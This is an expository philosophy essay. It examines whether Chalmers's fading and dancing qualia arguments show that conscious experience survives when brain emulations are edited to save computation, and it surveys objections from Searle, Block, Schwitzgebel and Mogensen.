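# Fading qualia arguments and the stepwise pruning of emulated brains

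## Emulated brains, efficiency edits and functional organization

A brain emulation, often called an upload, is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain's owner would. In the usual proposal, a laboratory would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, image them, work out from the images which neurons connect to which, and load the result into a model of how neurons behave. If the model were good enough, the program would answer questions, recall the owner's childhood and complain of headaches. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether it would also feel the headaches. A newer dispute is about what would happen to such feelings, if they exist, when someone edits the program to use less computation.

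No one has yet emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. In September 2026 an international consortium published a wiring map of all 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's central nervous system, the largest such map so far (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). Such maps show how many connections run between two neurons, but not how strong or fast those connections are. Mineault (2026) stressed this gap in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* after online demonstrations persuaded some people that flies had been uploaded to computers. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

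### Why anyone would prune an emulation

The motive for pruning an emulated brain is to reduce the computing power and memory it needs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that emulating even a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single high-end graphics processor could do the arithmetic but would hold less than a third of the data. A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list reducing these demands among the field's objectives, and say it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The first working emulations may well include a lot of detail that makes no difference to anything, and engineers will want to remove it. Demand for copies would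 strengthen the motive, because the number one can run depends on how much each costs. The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines the hope of using emulations to multiply trusted human thinking at a critical time.

Edits that each save little can together greatly reduce the computation an emulation needs. Suppose each edit cuts the program's current computation by 1 percent. After *n* edits, the program needs 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> of the original computation. Sixty-nine edits halve it, and 500 reduce it to 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7 percent, of the original. The computing power needed for one unpruned emulation could then run about 150 pruned ones.

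An engineer would presumably check each edit by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and keeping the change if the outputs match. The inputs can include questions about how the emulation feels. If those outputs match too, the edited program describes a headache in the same words as the unedited one. The tests would therefore not detect a loss of experience, and no other instrument would either, since we have no "consciousness meter", as Chalmers (2014) remarks in *Mind Uploading*. People discussing optimized uploads on internet forums have worried that hundreds of edits, each of which passed every outward check, could leave a program that talks about pain and color but experiences neither.

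Pruning can remove consciousness from an emulated brain only if the emulation was conscious to begin with. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes biological theorists, who hold that only living tissue can be conscious, from functionalists, who hold that the right causal structure is enough. If the biological theorists are right, the emulation had no experience before the first edit, so pruning cannot remove any. The question matters to people who, like Chalmers, expect a good emulation to be conscious.

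### Functional organization

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. A system has qualia if there is something it is like to be that system. The idea that a program could have qualia rests on a claim about which properties of the brain matter. Chalmers (1995) gives the standard version of this claim in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. In his view, qualia depend on the brain's functional organization, the abstract pattern of cause and effect among its parts, and the chemistry of neurons matters only indirectly.

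To specify a functional organization one has to give

- a number of parts,
- the states that each part can be in,
- the rules by which each part's next state depends on the present states of all the parts and on inputs from outside, and by which the outputs depend on the states of the parts.

The specification leaves open what the parts are made of.

A box has a button, a lamp and two internal parts, A and B, each of which can be on or off. At each tick, A goes on if someone is pressing the button and off if not. B takes the state A had one tick earlier. The lamp lights if A and B were both on one tick earlier. These rules describe the box's whole functional organization, and they make the lamp come on just after someone has pressed the button for two ticks in a row. The same organization could be built from relays, water valves, or two people with flags.

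Now take a second box with the same button and lamp but only one part, a dial with positions 0, 1 and 2. When no one is pressing, the dial drops to 0. When someone is, it moves up by one and stops at 2. The lamp lights if the dial stood at 2 one tick earlier. Here are both boxes over four ticks, starting with A and B off and the dial at 0:

| Tick | Button | First box: A | First box: B | Second box: dial | Lamp on either box |
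|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressed | on | off | 1 | off |
| 2 | pressed | on | on | 2 | off |
| 3 | released | off | on | 0 | on |
| 4 | released | off | off | 0 | off |

The lamps agree here and would agree for any sequence of presses, but the internal states behave differently. Between ticks 3 and 4, the first box changes state while the dial stays where it is. At tick 3, part B still carries a trace of the press at tick 2, which the dial has lost. Because A is already off, that trace can never reach the lamp, so no one could detect it using only the button and the lamp.

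A physical thing must do more than go through the right states once to have a given organization. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, requires that it *would* make the right transition in every possible case, including cases that never come up. The first box has eight cases, since A and B have four possible combinations and the button has two positions. A film of the box at work does not meet this requirement.

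### Grain and isomorphs

The same object has many functional organizations, depending on how finely we divide it. If we treat the whole first box as a single part and count "A off, B on" and "A off, B off" as one state, the box has exactly the same organization as the dial, although the two boxes still differ at a finer grain. So a claim that two systems share their organization is incomplete unless it specifies the grain.

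Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. For brains, he thinks the level of neurons probably suffices and a coarser one might. But in the toy case, the coarse description already determines everything the box will do. Chalmers himself notes that any system with finitely many parts and states has a one-part counterpart with identical inputs and outputs. In the same discussion, he prefers descriptions with many parts because they constrain a system's causal structure much more tightly, and he words the requirement a little more strongly, as a level fine enough to determine the *causation* of behavior. He seems to need the stronger wording, because if any grain that determined behavior were enough, the system's internal structure would be irrelevant to the account. But neither wording specifies exactly how much internal structure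 an engineer may remove.

Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same functional organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states. Chalmers adds the second condition because otherwise a sleeping twin would count as an isomorph of a waking one. A perfect upload would be an isomorph of the brain it came from. In Chalmers's version, one computational element duplicates the input-output behavior of each neuron, and of any other component that matters, and the system is connected to artificial eyes and limbs or to a virtual world. This assumes that a computer can calculate what a neuron does. If it cannot, no program is an isomorph of a brain, and the question of what such an isomorph would feel does not arise.

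### What organizational invariance claims

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original. Most properties do not carry over to functional isomorphs. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, and a stomach rebuilt from metal parts with the same causal pattern would not digest anything. Being a computer does carry over, since a simulated computer really computes, and according to the principle, so does consciousness. Chalmers defends the principle with two thought experiments, one about gradually replacing neurons (the fading qualia argument) and one about switching between two equivalent circuits (the dancing qualia argument). He argues that they make the alternatives implausible, but says explicitly that they are not a proof.

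*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) restates the principle with an added requirement that the relevant organization belong to the system itself and not merely to an observer's description of it. This requirement is sensible for emulations. A programmer can label a block of memory "visual cortex", but the label is no evidence that anything in the machine has the causal relations found in a visual cortex.

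Two features of the principle are easy to lose sight of, and both affect what it can do for a pruned emulation.

Under the principle, having the same organization is sufficient for having the same experience, but it does not follow that a different organization means a different experience. Suppose that an edit to an emulation resembles the step from the first box to the dial, and removes some internal distinction that no output depended on. The edited program is then no longer an isomorph of the original at the finer grain. The principle gives no reason to favor any one answer about whether its experience is unchanged, altered or gone. An argument that the edit is harmless, or that it is fatal, therefore needs a further premise.

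The principle also concerns what the actual laws of nature allow. Chalmers grants that an isomorph with no experience is conceivable and may be logically possible. He compares this to relativity, since being able to make sense of a world without relativity doesn't count against Einstein. Likewise, being able to imagine a silicon brain without experience is no objection to the principle. Nor does the principle imply that experience is nothing over and above organization. It holds that in our world this organization reliably comes with experience, much as mass comes with gravitational attraction. Possibility under the actual laws of nature is the kind that matters to an engineer deciding whether to keep an edit.

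### Keeping the organization and keeping the behavior

An edit is organization-preserving if it changes the material or hardware but keeps the functional organization the same at the chosen grain, such as rebuilding the first box with water valves instead of relays. An edit is behavior-preserving if the same inputs still produce the same outputs, whatever happens inside, as when someone replaces A and B with the dial. Because organization determines outputs, an organization-preserving edit also preserves behavior. A behavior-preserving edit may not preserve organization, and the engineer's checks test only for behavior.

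"The same outputs" may mean the same for every possible input or only for the inputs that someone has tried. For anything as complicated as a person, testing can show only the second. For example, if a box lights its lamp only when someone presses its button twice in a row, an empty box with a dead lamp will pass any test that doesn't include two presses in a row.

Zanichelli and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in engineering terms. They call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal causal dynamics, and an emulation if it matches the outputs by reproducing those dynamics at a chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the stored memory or report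 that there was none. In these terms, pruning that aims only to preserve behavior could gradually turn an emulation into a simulation, with each step too small for anyone to object to.

How much that matters depends on one's theory of mind. According to input-output functionalism, any system that maps inputs to outputs as a given brain does has the same mental life as that brain, whatever its internal workings, so an edit that preserved behavior over all possible inputs would be safe by definition. Chalmers rejects this. He argues that two systems with different minds could behave alike, and that a system with no mind might match any behavior. His example of a mindless system is the philosopher Ned Block's giant lookup table, which stores a response for every possible input. For anyone who agrees with him, passing every behavioral test does not settle whether an edit preserved the emulation's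 mental life.

Eight kinds of edit, then, run from the most conservative to the most drastic:

1. replacing neurons one by one with equivalent parts
2. switching between an original circuit and its replacement
3. removing duplicate parts and cutting the brain down
4. deleting branches that the program never takes
5. replacing a circuit with a simpler one that gives the same outputs
6. rewriting feedback loops as one-way computation
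7. compressing the whole program while its answers stay the same
8. removing faculties that the work does not need

The list orders the edits by how much of the original causal organization they preserve. Replacing neurons and switching circuits both preserve all of it at the level of neurons, so Chalmers's principle applies to them directly. Switching saves no money, but it is included because it is the sharpest test of whether a replacement that does save money changes what the subject feels. Removing duplicates and unused branches takes away parts that apparently contributed nothing. Simplifying circuits, unrolling loops and compression preserve only the outputs of progressively larger parts of the program, from one circuit to the entire brain. Removing faculties also changes behavior, but competition between emulations might still reward it. For example, an emulation without a sense of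 smell will fail a question about how coffee smells, but an employer who checks only its bookkeeping has no reason to ask one.

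## Replacing neurons one by one with equivalent parts

The mildest edit replaces one part of a brain with another that does the same job. The organization at the level of neurons stays the same, so if experience could not survive this edit, it would be unlikely to survive the others. Chalmers concludes from his fading qualia argument that experience does survive. He published the argument in 1995 and expanded it in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he credits three earlier writers with versions of the scenario. Pylyshyn described the gradual replacement of neurons in 1980 but built no systematic argument on it. Savitt and Cuda, writing between 1980 and 1985, gave arguments much like Chalmers's but drew slightly different conclusions.

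### From a person to Robot

Chalmers argues by reductio. He assumes the view he rejects, that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could have no experience at all, and looks for an absurd consequence. He calls this isomorph Robot and supposes that its brain has a silicon chip wherever the person's has a neuron.

Surgeons could then turn the person into a copy of Robot in small steps. They first replace one neuron with a chip. The chip has tiny sensors that pick up the electrical and chemical signals the neuron used to receive, and effectors that send out whatever the neuron would have sent in response. The surrounding neurons get the same signals as before, so they behave as before. The surgeons then replace the neuron next to the chip. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they don't need sensors and effectors between them. As the cluster of chips grows, chemistry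 remains only outside it and along its border, and after the last replacement no chemistry that matters is left. If glial cells, which sit among the neurons, turn out to do relevant work, the surgeons replace those as well.

Chalmers allows a chip to simulate the processes inside the neuron or to look up each answer in a table, provided that it gives the right output for every input. The chip may have little room to store the chemicals it must release, but a small reservoir is enough because the argument needs the match to last only a few seconds. Cao and Godfrey-Smith doubt that nature allows isomorphs of a conscious brain that contain no living cells, but Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that organizational invariance concerns only what such an isomorph would experience if there were one.

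The whole argument has seven steps:

1. Suppose that Robot, an isomorph of a conscious person, has no experience.
2. A series of isomorphs leads from the person to Robot, each differing from the one before by a single neuron.
3. Along the series, then, rich experience either vanishes in one step or fades over many.
4. Replacing one neuron does not make rich experience vanish.
5. If experience fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but judges its faint experiences to be vivid.
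6. No conscious being whose reasoning is in order is that badly wrong about its own present experience.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is false, and Robot is conscious.

Nearly all the dispute is about steps 3, 4 and 6.

### Could experience vanish at a single step?

If rich experience vanished at one step, replacing a single neuron would take someone from the full experience of watching a basketball game to no experience at all. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. Any particular threshold, such as a quarter or half of the brain, would be arbitrary. The critical neuron could also be replaced a few molecules at a time, and then replacing just a few molecules would end the experience. The laws connecting brains with experience would contain a jump unlike any in the fundamental laws we know, where one quantity depends smoothly on another.

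He adds that we could make experience blink on and off at will by swapping the critical neuron and its chip back and forth. This may be less strange than it sounds, since Mogensen mentions evidence that ordinary experience comes in separate frames, with gaps that go unnoticed because no one is conscious during them. But even if experience does come in frames, that gives no reason to think that replacing a single neuron could end the sequence for good.

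A better objection comes from systems in which a small push has a large effect. Sebastián and Martínez proposed a model of this kind in 2024, which Mogensen describes and criticizes. They let *H* stand for the vividness of someone's experience and let *L* rise and fall with the number of active neurons. Vividness then changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*<sup>3</sup> − *H*<sup>5</sup>

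Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. One solution is *H* = 0, which means no experience. The others satisfy *H*<sup>2</sup> = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*))/2, and the plus sign gives the stable one. There, vividness is 1 at *L* = 0, about 0.77 at *L* = −0.24, and about 0.71 at *L* = −0.25. Below −0.25 the square root has no real value, so vividness can only settle at zero. The scale for *L* evidently has to run below zero for the model to work. Someone losing neurons one at a time would keep fairly vivid experience for a long while, and then one more loss would make it slide to zero.

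Chalmers had anticipated examples like this and replied that the quantity still passes through intermediate values. Mogensen makes the same point about the model, in which *H* falls from 0.71 to 0 through every value in between. While *H* falls, the subject has faint experience but reports vivid experience, so the model contains a brief case of fading. Mogensen also objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. That seems right, though their model does show that the *settled* level of experience could drop sharply after a tiny change without any jump in the underlying law. This weakens Chalmers's case against sudden disappearance, because the only faded subject left might exist too briefly for anyone to form a considered judgment.

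### Joe at the basketball game

The alternative is that experience fades, and Chalmers asks what it would be like to be someone in the middle of the series. The person at the start has a throbbing headache and is watching basketball players in bright red and yellow, among shouting fans and the smell of junk food. Robot, at the far end, sits in the same seat and has no conscious experience. Joe, halfway between them, is still conscious, but less so.

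Chalmers gives one example of what fading might involve, since nobody knows exactly. Joe sees tepid pink where the person sees bright red, and some shades that look different to the person look the same to him. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a faint twinge. But Joe is the person's functional isomorph, so he still exclaims about the bright uniforms, lists the many shades of red he can see and complains about the noise. If a judgment depends on how a state functions in the mind, he also *judges* that the uniforms look bright to him. He is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out.

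Experience fades in everyday life too, but function changes with it. Someone falling asleep has dimmer experiences and stops believing that he is wide awake. A dog's experience of color is presumably poorer than ours, and its eyes also distinguish fewer colors. Joe is different because his visual system still distinguishes all the wavelengths that the person's does, and his thinking makes full use of these distinctions, but his experience supposedly does not reflect them.

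Mogensen mentions Nick Bostrom's suggestion that Joe's experience differs from the person's in quantity but not in quality, in which case the colors would not be pale. Chalmers's argument concerns the more natural reading, on which fading changes what the experience is like.

### Why Joe's judgments matter

The argument now depends on the introspective accuracy premise, which is that a rational, attentive conscious being is not massively wrong about its own present experience. The premise allows small mistakes, such as misjudging how sharp one's vision is at the edges. It also allows large mistakes by people whose thinking is impaired, and Chalmers uses this exception to account for patients who deny that they are blind. The exception does not cover Joe, because he reasons as well as the person he came from.

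Chalmers treats the premise as an observed regularity, not a logical truth: in all familiar cases, beings who have experiences and the concepts to think about them can judge them reasonably well when they are neither distracted nor irrational. He grants that someone like Joe can be described without contradiction. But if Joe existed, he would show that a being can be wrong about its experiences on a large scale even when its reasoning is unimpaired. We have no evidence that this happens, and Chalmers thinks there is good reason to expect that it doesn't.

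The premise produces a conflict only if Joe really makes the mistaken judgments, so Chalmers has to show that Joe believes what he says. An actor playing the spectator could shout about the bright uniforms while looking at gray ones without being wrong about his own experience, because he would know that he saw gray.

Chalmers considers the objection that his argument proves too much. A critic might try to build a series from a person to any system that behaves like the person, including Block's giant lookup table, and conclude in the same way that the table is conscious. Chalmers replies that his argument relies on isomorphs having the same cognitive structure as the original, and therefore the same judgments. A perfect actor need not share those judgments, and neither need the table or the intermediate systems, which work by quite different mechanisms. He also doubts that anyone could get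 from a person to such a table by small steps while keeping the behavior constant. If the steps were large, a sudden loss of experience would be less implausible.

This reply limits what the argument can show about a pruned emulation. Preserving a brain's organization guarantees that its judgments are preserved, but preserving only its behavior does not. An emulation that still types "my head hurts" after an edit might still judge that its head hurts, or it might only produce the sentence. If it only produces the sentence, then a loss of experience involves no mistaken judgment, and the fading qualia argument gives no reason to rule that loss out.

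### Searle's silent patient

John Searle, a philosopher who holds that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain, described a replacement case in 1992 in which the patient is not mistaken about his experience. As silicon replaces more of his brain, his field of experience shrinks, and he knows it. Doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. If such a case were possible, experience could fade without violating the accuracy premise, since the patient's beliefs would be true but have no effect on what his body does.

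Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could underlie these beliefs. A belief such as "I can't see anything" must correspond to some process, even if it doesn't affect behavior, unless beliefs are independent of the brain. The remaining neurons are a subset of the original ones, doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying the game. The chips copy the neurons they replaced, and Searle would not attribute the beliefs to silicon. The only other candidate is an interaction between neurons and silicon that doesn't change how either fires, which Chalmers regards as magic. He allows that a change of material might just conceivably turn an experience from red to blue, but not that it could turn "nice basketball game" into horror while every part of the system worked as before.

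One could still object that a belief about one's experience is partly made up of the experience itself. Joe's belief that the uniforms look *like that* would then change as the red turned pink, and it might stay true. But Searle describes much more than a changing belief of this kind. His patient is amazed, wants to shout and notices that he can't control his voice. Those states involve comparing and planning, and no part of the system is doing either.

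Searle also considers a patient whom the implants slowly paralyze. Chalmers sets this case aside because such implants do not reproduce the brain's organization, so the principle does not apply to them.

The reply has a practical use for emulations. An engineer who moves an emulation to new hardware can compare the state of every simulated neuron on both machines. If the states match throughout, the new version has no hidden memory in which an unexpressed protest could accumulate.

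### Is it only a heap argument?

Some readers have dismissed the fading qualia argument because it moves along a series by tiny steps, as sorites arguments do. Sorites arguments are named after the Greek word for a heap. For example, a million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. Such arguments go wrong by ignoring the vague cases in the middle.

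The argument would deserve dismissal if it ran as follows: a person is conscious, replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, and therefore Robot is conscious. Chalmers points out that he never uses the second claim. He accepts that there could be a continuum from rich experience to none, then argues on separate grounds that the systems along it would be implausible. His case against sudden disappearance rules out only a *large* drop in experience at a small step. It is compatible with a step from the very faintest glimmer to nothing, and Mogensen reads him as allowing such a step, at least for the sake of argument.

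So the charge fails as an objection to the argument's form. But it suggests a different objection, which Mogensen develops, that the middle of the series may be vague in a way that neither of Chalmers's two options covers.

### Whether Joe's introspection is working

Whether Joe can be massively mistaken yet free of pathology depends on the standard for pathology. Chalmers judges by function, and since Joe is an isomorph of the original person, his processes work as well as that person's. Block rejects this standard in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). According to Mogensen, Block's objection is that Joe's introspective processes are completely misfiring, because they report vivid experiences when his experiences are faint, which is naturally called a pathology. Defining pathology so that no isomorph of a healthy person can have one begs the question against anyone who thinks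 that the material matters to experience.

Block's point is hard to answer. The purpose of introspection is to tell us about our experience, and if experience depends partly on what the brain is made of, a process can pass along all the usual signals and still fail at that purpose. The regularity Chalmers cites does not help much, because it comes from people with entirely biological brains, and the dispute is about whether it extends to people whose brains are not entirely biological. Mogensen agrees that the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, but adds that something about Joe's case is intuitively bizarre and that he would not be surprised if someone found a repair.

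Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. He says that anyone who already believes Robot's reports of its experiences doesn't need Chalmers's argument. It is meant for people who are undecided about Robot and don't take its praise of the bright red uniforms as evidence of experience. But Joe says the same things for the same functional reasons, so it is unclear why they should believe Joe.

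One could start with the person, whom everyone trusts, and extend that trust along the series, or start with Robot and extend distrust back toward the person. Schwitzgebel imagines two systems close together in the series. The later one is unconscious if Robot is, and the earlier one might have faded experience. To be consistent, the listener must doubt the later system's reports. It is then unclear what would make the earlier system's reports trustworthy, since the two differ so little.

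Schwitzgebel also explains how the error would come about. Suppose, to simplify, that introspection takes place in a module that receives a signal from the visual areas at the back of the brain and judges from it whether an experience of red is going on. Suppose surgeons then replace the visual areas with silicon chips, and that silicon has no experience. The chips are designed to send exactly the signal the neurons would have sent, so the module must still judge that an experience of red is going on. Schwitzgebel had used nearly the same example in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010) against Chalmers's companion argument about switching circuits. In the later post, he compares the error to looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light green. Even someone with excellent eyesight would report a green tree, and the device would fully explain the mistake.

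If introspection can never be wrong, a process that does not detect a real experience is not introspection, even if it leads to the same words. Robot then does not introspect, but the listener still has to ask whether Joe does, so the assumption does not help.

Chalmers has a partial reply to Schwitzgebel's worry. His premise concerns conscious beings, and he says of the wholly dark case that "there is nobody in there to be wrong." Robot's false reports are therefore no exception to the premise, whereas Joe's would be, which gives a reason to treat them differently. But the worry remains. If replacing neurons could make Robot's reports false by leaving the signals in place and removing what they are about, the same mechanism would be at work in Joe, half of whose neurons have been replaced. Joe's partial consciousness does not repair the link between the replaced half and his reports.

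The argument still shows that anyone who denies that Robot has experiences must accept a gap between experience and judgment somewhere in the series. Schwitzgebel grants that treating everyone in the series as conscious and accurate is the more elegant view, but elegance is unlikely to persuade someone who suspects that nature is inelegant in this respect. He thinks Chalmers's conclusion is probably right for a different reason. Many behaviorally sophisticated species probably exist in the universe, and he thinks it would be unlikely luck if humans were among the few made of the material that consciousness requires.

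### When there is no fact about whether Joe is conscious

Block and Schwitzgebel attack the accuracy premise. Mogensen leaves it alone and argues that a believer in biological consciousness can accept it. On his account, experience neither vanishes abruptly nor grows paler. Instead it becomes indeterminate whether the subject has the original experience, and at every stage it is definite that the subject has no other. The series has three stretches, with no sharp lines between them:

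| Part of the series | Has the original vivid experience? | Has some fainter experience? | Is conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the person | yes | no | yes |
| Middle | indeterminate | no | indeterminate |
| Near Robot | no | no | no |

Joe belongs in the middle row, with beings who are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. If he is conscious at all, his experience of red is as vivid as the person's, so nobody in the series is conscious and also mistaken about how vivid things look. Joe may believe that he is definitely conscious, and he would be wrong. But no observed regularity covers beings like him, because there is no agreed example of one.

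Mogensen compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny pieces of it with gold. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it always clearly depicts Aristotle. Mogensen suggests that an experience might similarly be a particular pattern of activity across the brain. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes unclear whether it still counts as a pattern of *brain* activity.

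#### Vagueness

The proposal requires consciousness to have borderline cases, but many philosophers, including Chalmers, have the intuition that there either is something it is like to be a system or there is not. Mogensen replies that explicit arguments for this view are few and face serious difficulties. Life developed from single cells to humans by small changes, and it seems incredible that a sharp line separates the last unconscious ancestor from the first conscious one. It is also vague what counts as a brain, so denying that experience has borderline cases comes close to denying that experience is brain activity.

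A further difficulty is that sudden disappearance seems to return under two theories of vagueness. On the theory that Mogensen prefers for this purpose, a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. It is not true of any particular neuron that experience ended there, because the end falls at different neurons under different precise meanings. But it falls at some neuron under each of them, so the sentence "some neuron marks the end" is true. Other philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know, which implies that there is a particular neuron at which vivid experience stops.

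Mogensen answers with an analogy to handwriting. Someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but every legible sentence still describes bright yellow socks. Similarly, whatever carries the content of experience could decay while the content stays vivid, until nothing is left to carry it. Joe's failure to notice the decay would be unsurprising, since we mostly learn about our experience by attending to what it presents, such as the blue of the sky.

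Mogensen uses the analogy to make a sudden ending intelligible, and it does. But the two cases differ in a way that favors Chalmers. As the pencil marks fade, they become harder to read, and the sentence is lost because the marks can do less. In the replacement series, the chips can do everything the neurons did. Calling the carrier of experience "degraded" in that series assumes that being less biological means being worse at carrying experience. People who hold a biological theory already believe this, so Mogensen has shown that they can be consistent, but he has not given anyone else a reason to accept their theory.

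#### Holism

Suppose the surgeons first replace all and only the neurons that handle vision, rather than picking neurons at random. The neurons for sound, smell and pain remain. A biological theorist would naturally say that Joe now hears the crowd and feels his headache but sees nothing. Yet he reports bright uniforms and thinks he sees them. On this view, he is definitely conscious and rational but wrong about an entire sense, so the fading qualia argument regains its force.

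To block this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Activity in the pain areas amounts to a conscious headache only as part of one brain-wide pattern that joins sight, sound and pain. After the surgery, that pattern remains and vision still contributes to it, but some of it runs on silicon. If the pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the whole experience, including sight, and if it doesn't, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether he has the whole experience, it is also indeterminate whether he has each part.

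People blinded by damage to the visual cortex might look like counterexamples, since they clearly still have the rest of their experience. Mogensen replies that their brains have formed a complete pattern that lacks visual information, whereas in Joe that information is present and contributes to the whole.

Strangely, the assumption still implies that replacing neurons that handle only vision can make it indeterminate whether Joe has a headache, even though every neuron that handles pain is intact and active. A biological theorist who thinks that living tissue produces pain locally will find that hard to accept. Mogensen acknowledges that the assumption is a separate commitment, which one can reject without begging the question against biological theories.

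Mogensen argues that holism would explain why everything a person experiences at one time belongs to a single overall experience, and that it fits theories in which information becomes conscious by being shared across the brain. Chalmers accepts a form of holism, with some caveats. The evidence against it comes mainly from theories such as Victor Lamme's, in which activity confined to the visual areas is enough for visual experience. But if those theories are right, an experience may never reach the processes responsible for reports, so introspection can fail to match experience even in healthy people. Mogensen concludes that defenders of the fading qualia argument have no reply to him if they accept holism, and undermine the accuracy premise if they reject it on Lamme's grounds.

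Someone might reject holism on other grounds and keep the premise. Mogensen cites Geoffrey Lee, who argues against holism without relying on a local theory. Such a person could still use the fading qualia argument, but it would then depend on a disputed claim about how experiences fit together, and so assume more than Chalmers's presentation in the 1990s suggested.

### What an engineer may change

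These objections matter most to biological theorists, who do not expect an emulation to be conscious. It would be odd for people who do expect it to trust replacing neurons with one kind of chip but distrust replacing that chip with a cheaper one, unless they could point to something special about the first chip. If they could, they would be in the position of Schwitzgebel's listener, and the argument would persuade them no more than it persuades him.

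For everyone else, the argument supports a range of savings. An engineer can move the emulation to more efficient processors, spread it over many machines or gather it onto a few. Chalmers allows isomorphs to differ in speed, so the engineer can also slow the emulation down. At a tenth of the speed, it needs a tenth of the processing power, though each thought takes as much computation as before.

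Chalmers extends the series to a case that resembles an ordinary computer, where a processor works through the neurons in turn and keeps their states in memory. Such a machine may seem too unlike a brain for the argument to cover, because it does not have one chip for each neuron. He replaces the neurons with tiny people who pass on the right signals, then has the people double up on their tasks, leaving written records of the state of each part, until one person does all the work. If the records still affect one another in the original pattern, he thinks that the system still has the experiences, and that the person only carries out the interactions between the records. A processor does much the same for the states in its memory. The conclusion depends on the records keeping the original pattern, so anyone who thinks that a set of records updated by a single worker no longer has the brain's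 causal organization will not accept that the series extends to this case.

The argument also allows a limited change to the software of an emulated brain. A program may replace a simulated neuron with a lookup table, just as a chip may, as long as the table gives the right response to every input the neuron could receive in every state it could be in. This changes nothing at the level of neurons, but it removes the steps by which the neuron reached its response. The change preserves conscious experience if the level of neurons is detailed enough to capture what matters for it, which Chalmers thinks likely but does not prove.

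New hardware may also round numbers differently, so that a simulated neuron occasionally fires slightly early or late. The result is then not strictly an isomorph. Chalmers briefly suggests that a similar argument would cover systems whose organization is only *similar* to a conscious one's. One could change the organization gradually while the subject stayed rational and kept most of its beliefs about its experience. If its experience faded during the change, the subject would be as badly mistaken as Joe. This is the most promising way to extend the argument from new hardware to actual pruning, but it requires showing that the subject's judgments survive each edit. Matching outputs cannot establish that, as the example of the actor illustrates.

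Even when the organization stays exactly the same, the fading qualia argument supports only the conclusion that experience remains present and equally rich. It does not rule out that replacing neurons with a new kind of chip would make red things look blue. The partly replaced systems would then see intermediate colors as bright and as finely distinguished as the original ones, and none of the systems would be massively wrong about its own experience. Chalmers needed a second thought experiment, dancing qualia, to argue that the colors also stay the same. In it, the change happens to a single subject who is watching for it.

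## Switching between an original circuit and its replacement

In the dancing qualia argument, Chalmers again starts from the view he rejects. He supposes that he sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue. A series of partly replaced brains leads from him to the isomorph, and he picks out the ones with 10 percent replaced, 20 percent, and so on up to 90, which makes ten steps in all. Red and blue differ too much for all ten steps to be unnoticeable, so at least one must be noticeable, meaning that a person who had both experiences could tell them apart. The systems on either side of that step differ in at most a tenth of their makeup.

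For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that these neighbors are himself and a system called Bill, who has silicon in one small region where Chalmers has neurons. He also supposes that Bill sees full blue, although a smaller noticeable difference would be enough.

Surgeons now build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup. It receives the same signals as the neurons it duplicates, so the two circuits stay synchronized, but a switch controls which one sends signals to the rest of the brain. While the neurons are connected, the backup affects nothing, and Chalmers still sees red. When someone flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over from the neurons. The working parts of his brain then match Bill's, so if Bill sees blue, Chalmers does too, and repeated switching makes the apple look alternately red and blue to him.

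Chalmers would notice none of this. The silicon circuit sends the same signals the neurons would have sent, so the rest of his brain carries on as before. He doesn't react, and his attention doesn't waver. If judgments depend on function, he makes no new ones. Even if they depend on something more, a swap that alters no signal could hardly make him think that his colors have flipped. So a rational person staring at an apple fails to notice his experience of it change from red to blue. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible and rejects the supposition that led to it.

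Chalmers adds that someone could in principle run the experiment, but that there would be no point because the subject would certainly report a constant red. He thinks this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But the circuit's design guarantees the report whether or not the colors change, so the report can't show whether they do. An engineer who built such a switch into an emulation would learn whether the new circuit was a faithful copy, but nothing more about what the emulation saw. The argument's force comes from the conviction that an attentive person could not miss such a change, and that conviction doesn't depend on running the experiment.

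### Lost experience

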